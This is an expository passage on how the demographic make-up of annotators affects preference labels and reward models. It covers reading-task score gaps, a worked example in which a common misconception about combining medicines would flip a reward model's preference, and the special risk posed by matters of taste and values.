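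Even when a question has a correct answer, some groups may be better at finding it than others. POPQUORN included a reading task in which 459 people highlighted the answer to a question in a short passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Pei and Jurgens link such gaps to unequal schooling and to how much people read at work. In a preference study, differences like these would change the number of wrong labels but seldom the ranking. If one group picks the correct reply 90% of the time and another picks it 70% of the time, the correct reply still ranks first in any mix of the two.

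The make-up of a sample can change which reply ranks higher when most people share a misconception. Suppose that 95% of health workers, but only 40% of other people, can tell which of two replies about combining medicines is correct and which is dangerous. A sample in which 5% of participants are health workers will prefer the correct reply only 43% of the time. Even if this sample matches the population perfectly, the reward model will learn to prefer the dangerous reply. Researchers need to recruit people with the relevant knowledge here, as Coyne recommends when participants supply evidence about a fact.

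Matters of taste and values carry the greatest risk, because the groups may fall on opposite sides of 50% without either being mistaken. Likely examples are jokes, politeness, offensive language, religion and politics, although the studies above suggest that most differences between broad demographic groups are much smaller than 50 points. Age, sex and race may be the wrong categories for some questions. For example, whether someone wants a religious reply to news of a death probably depends more on their faith than on their age.
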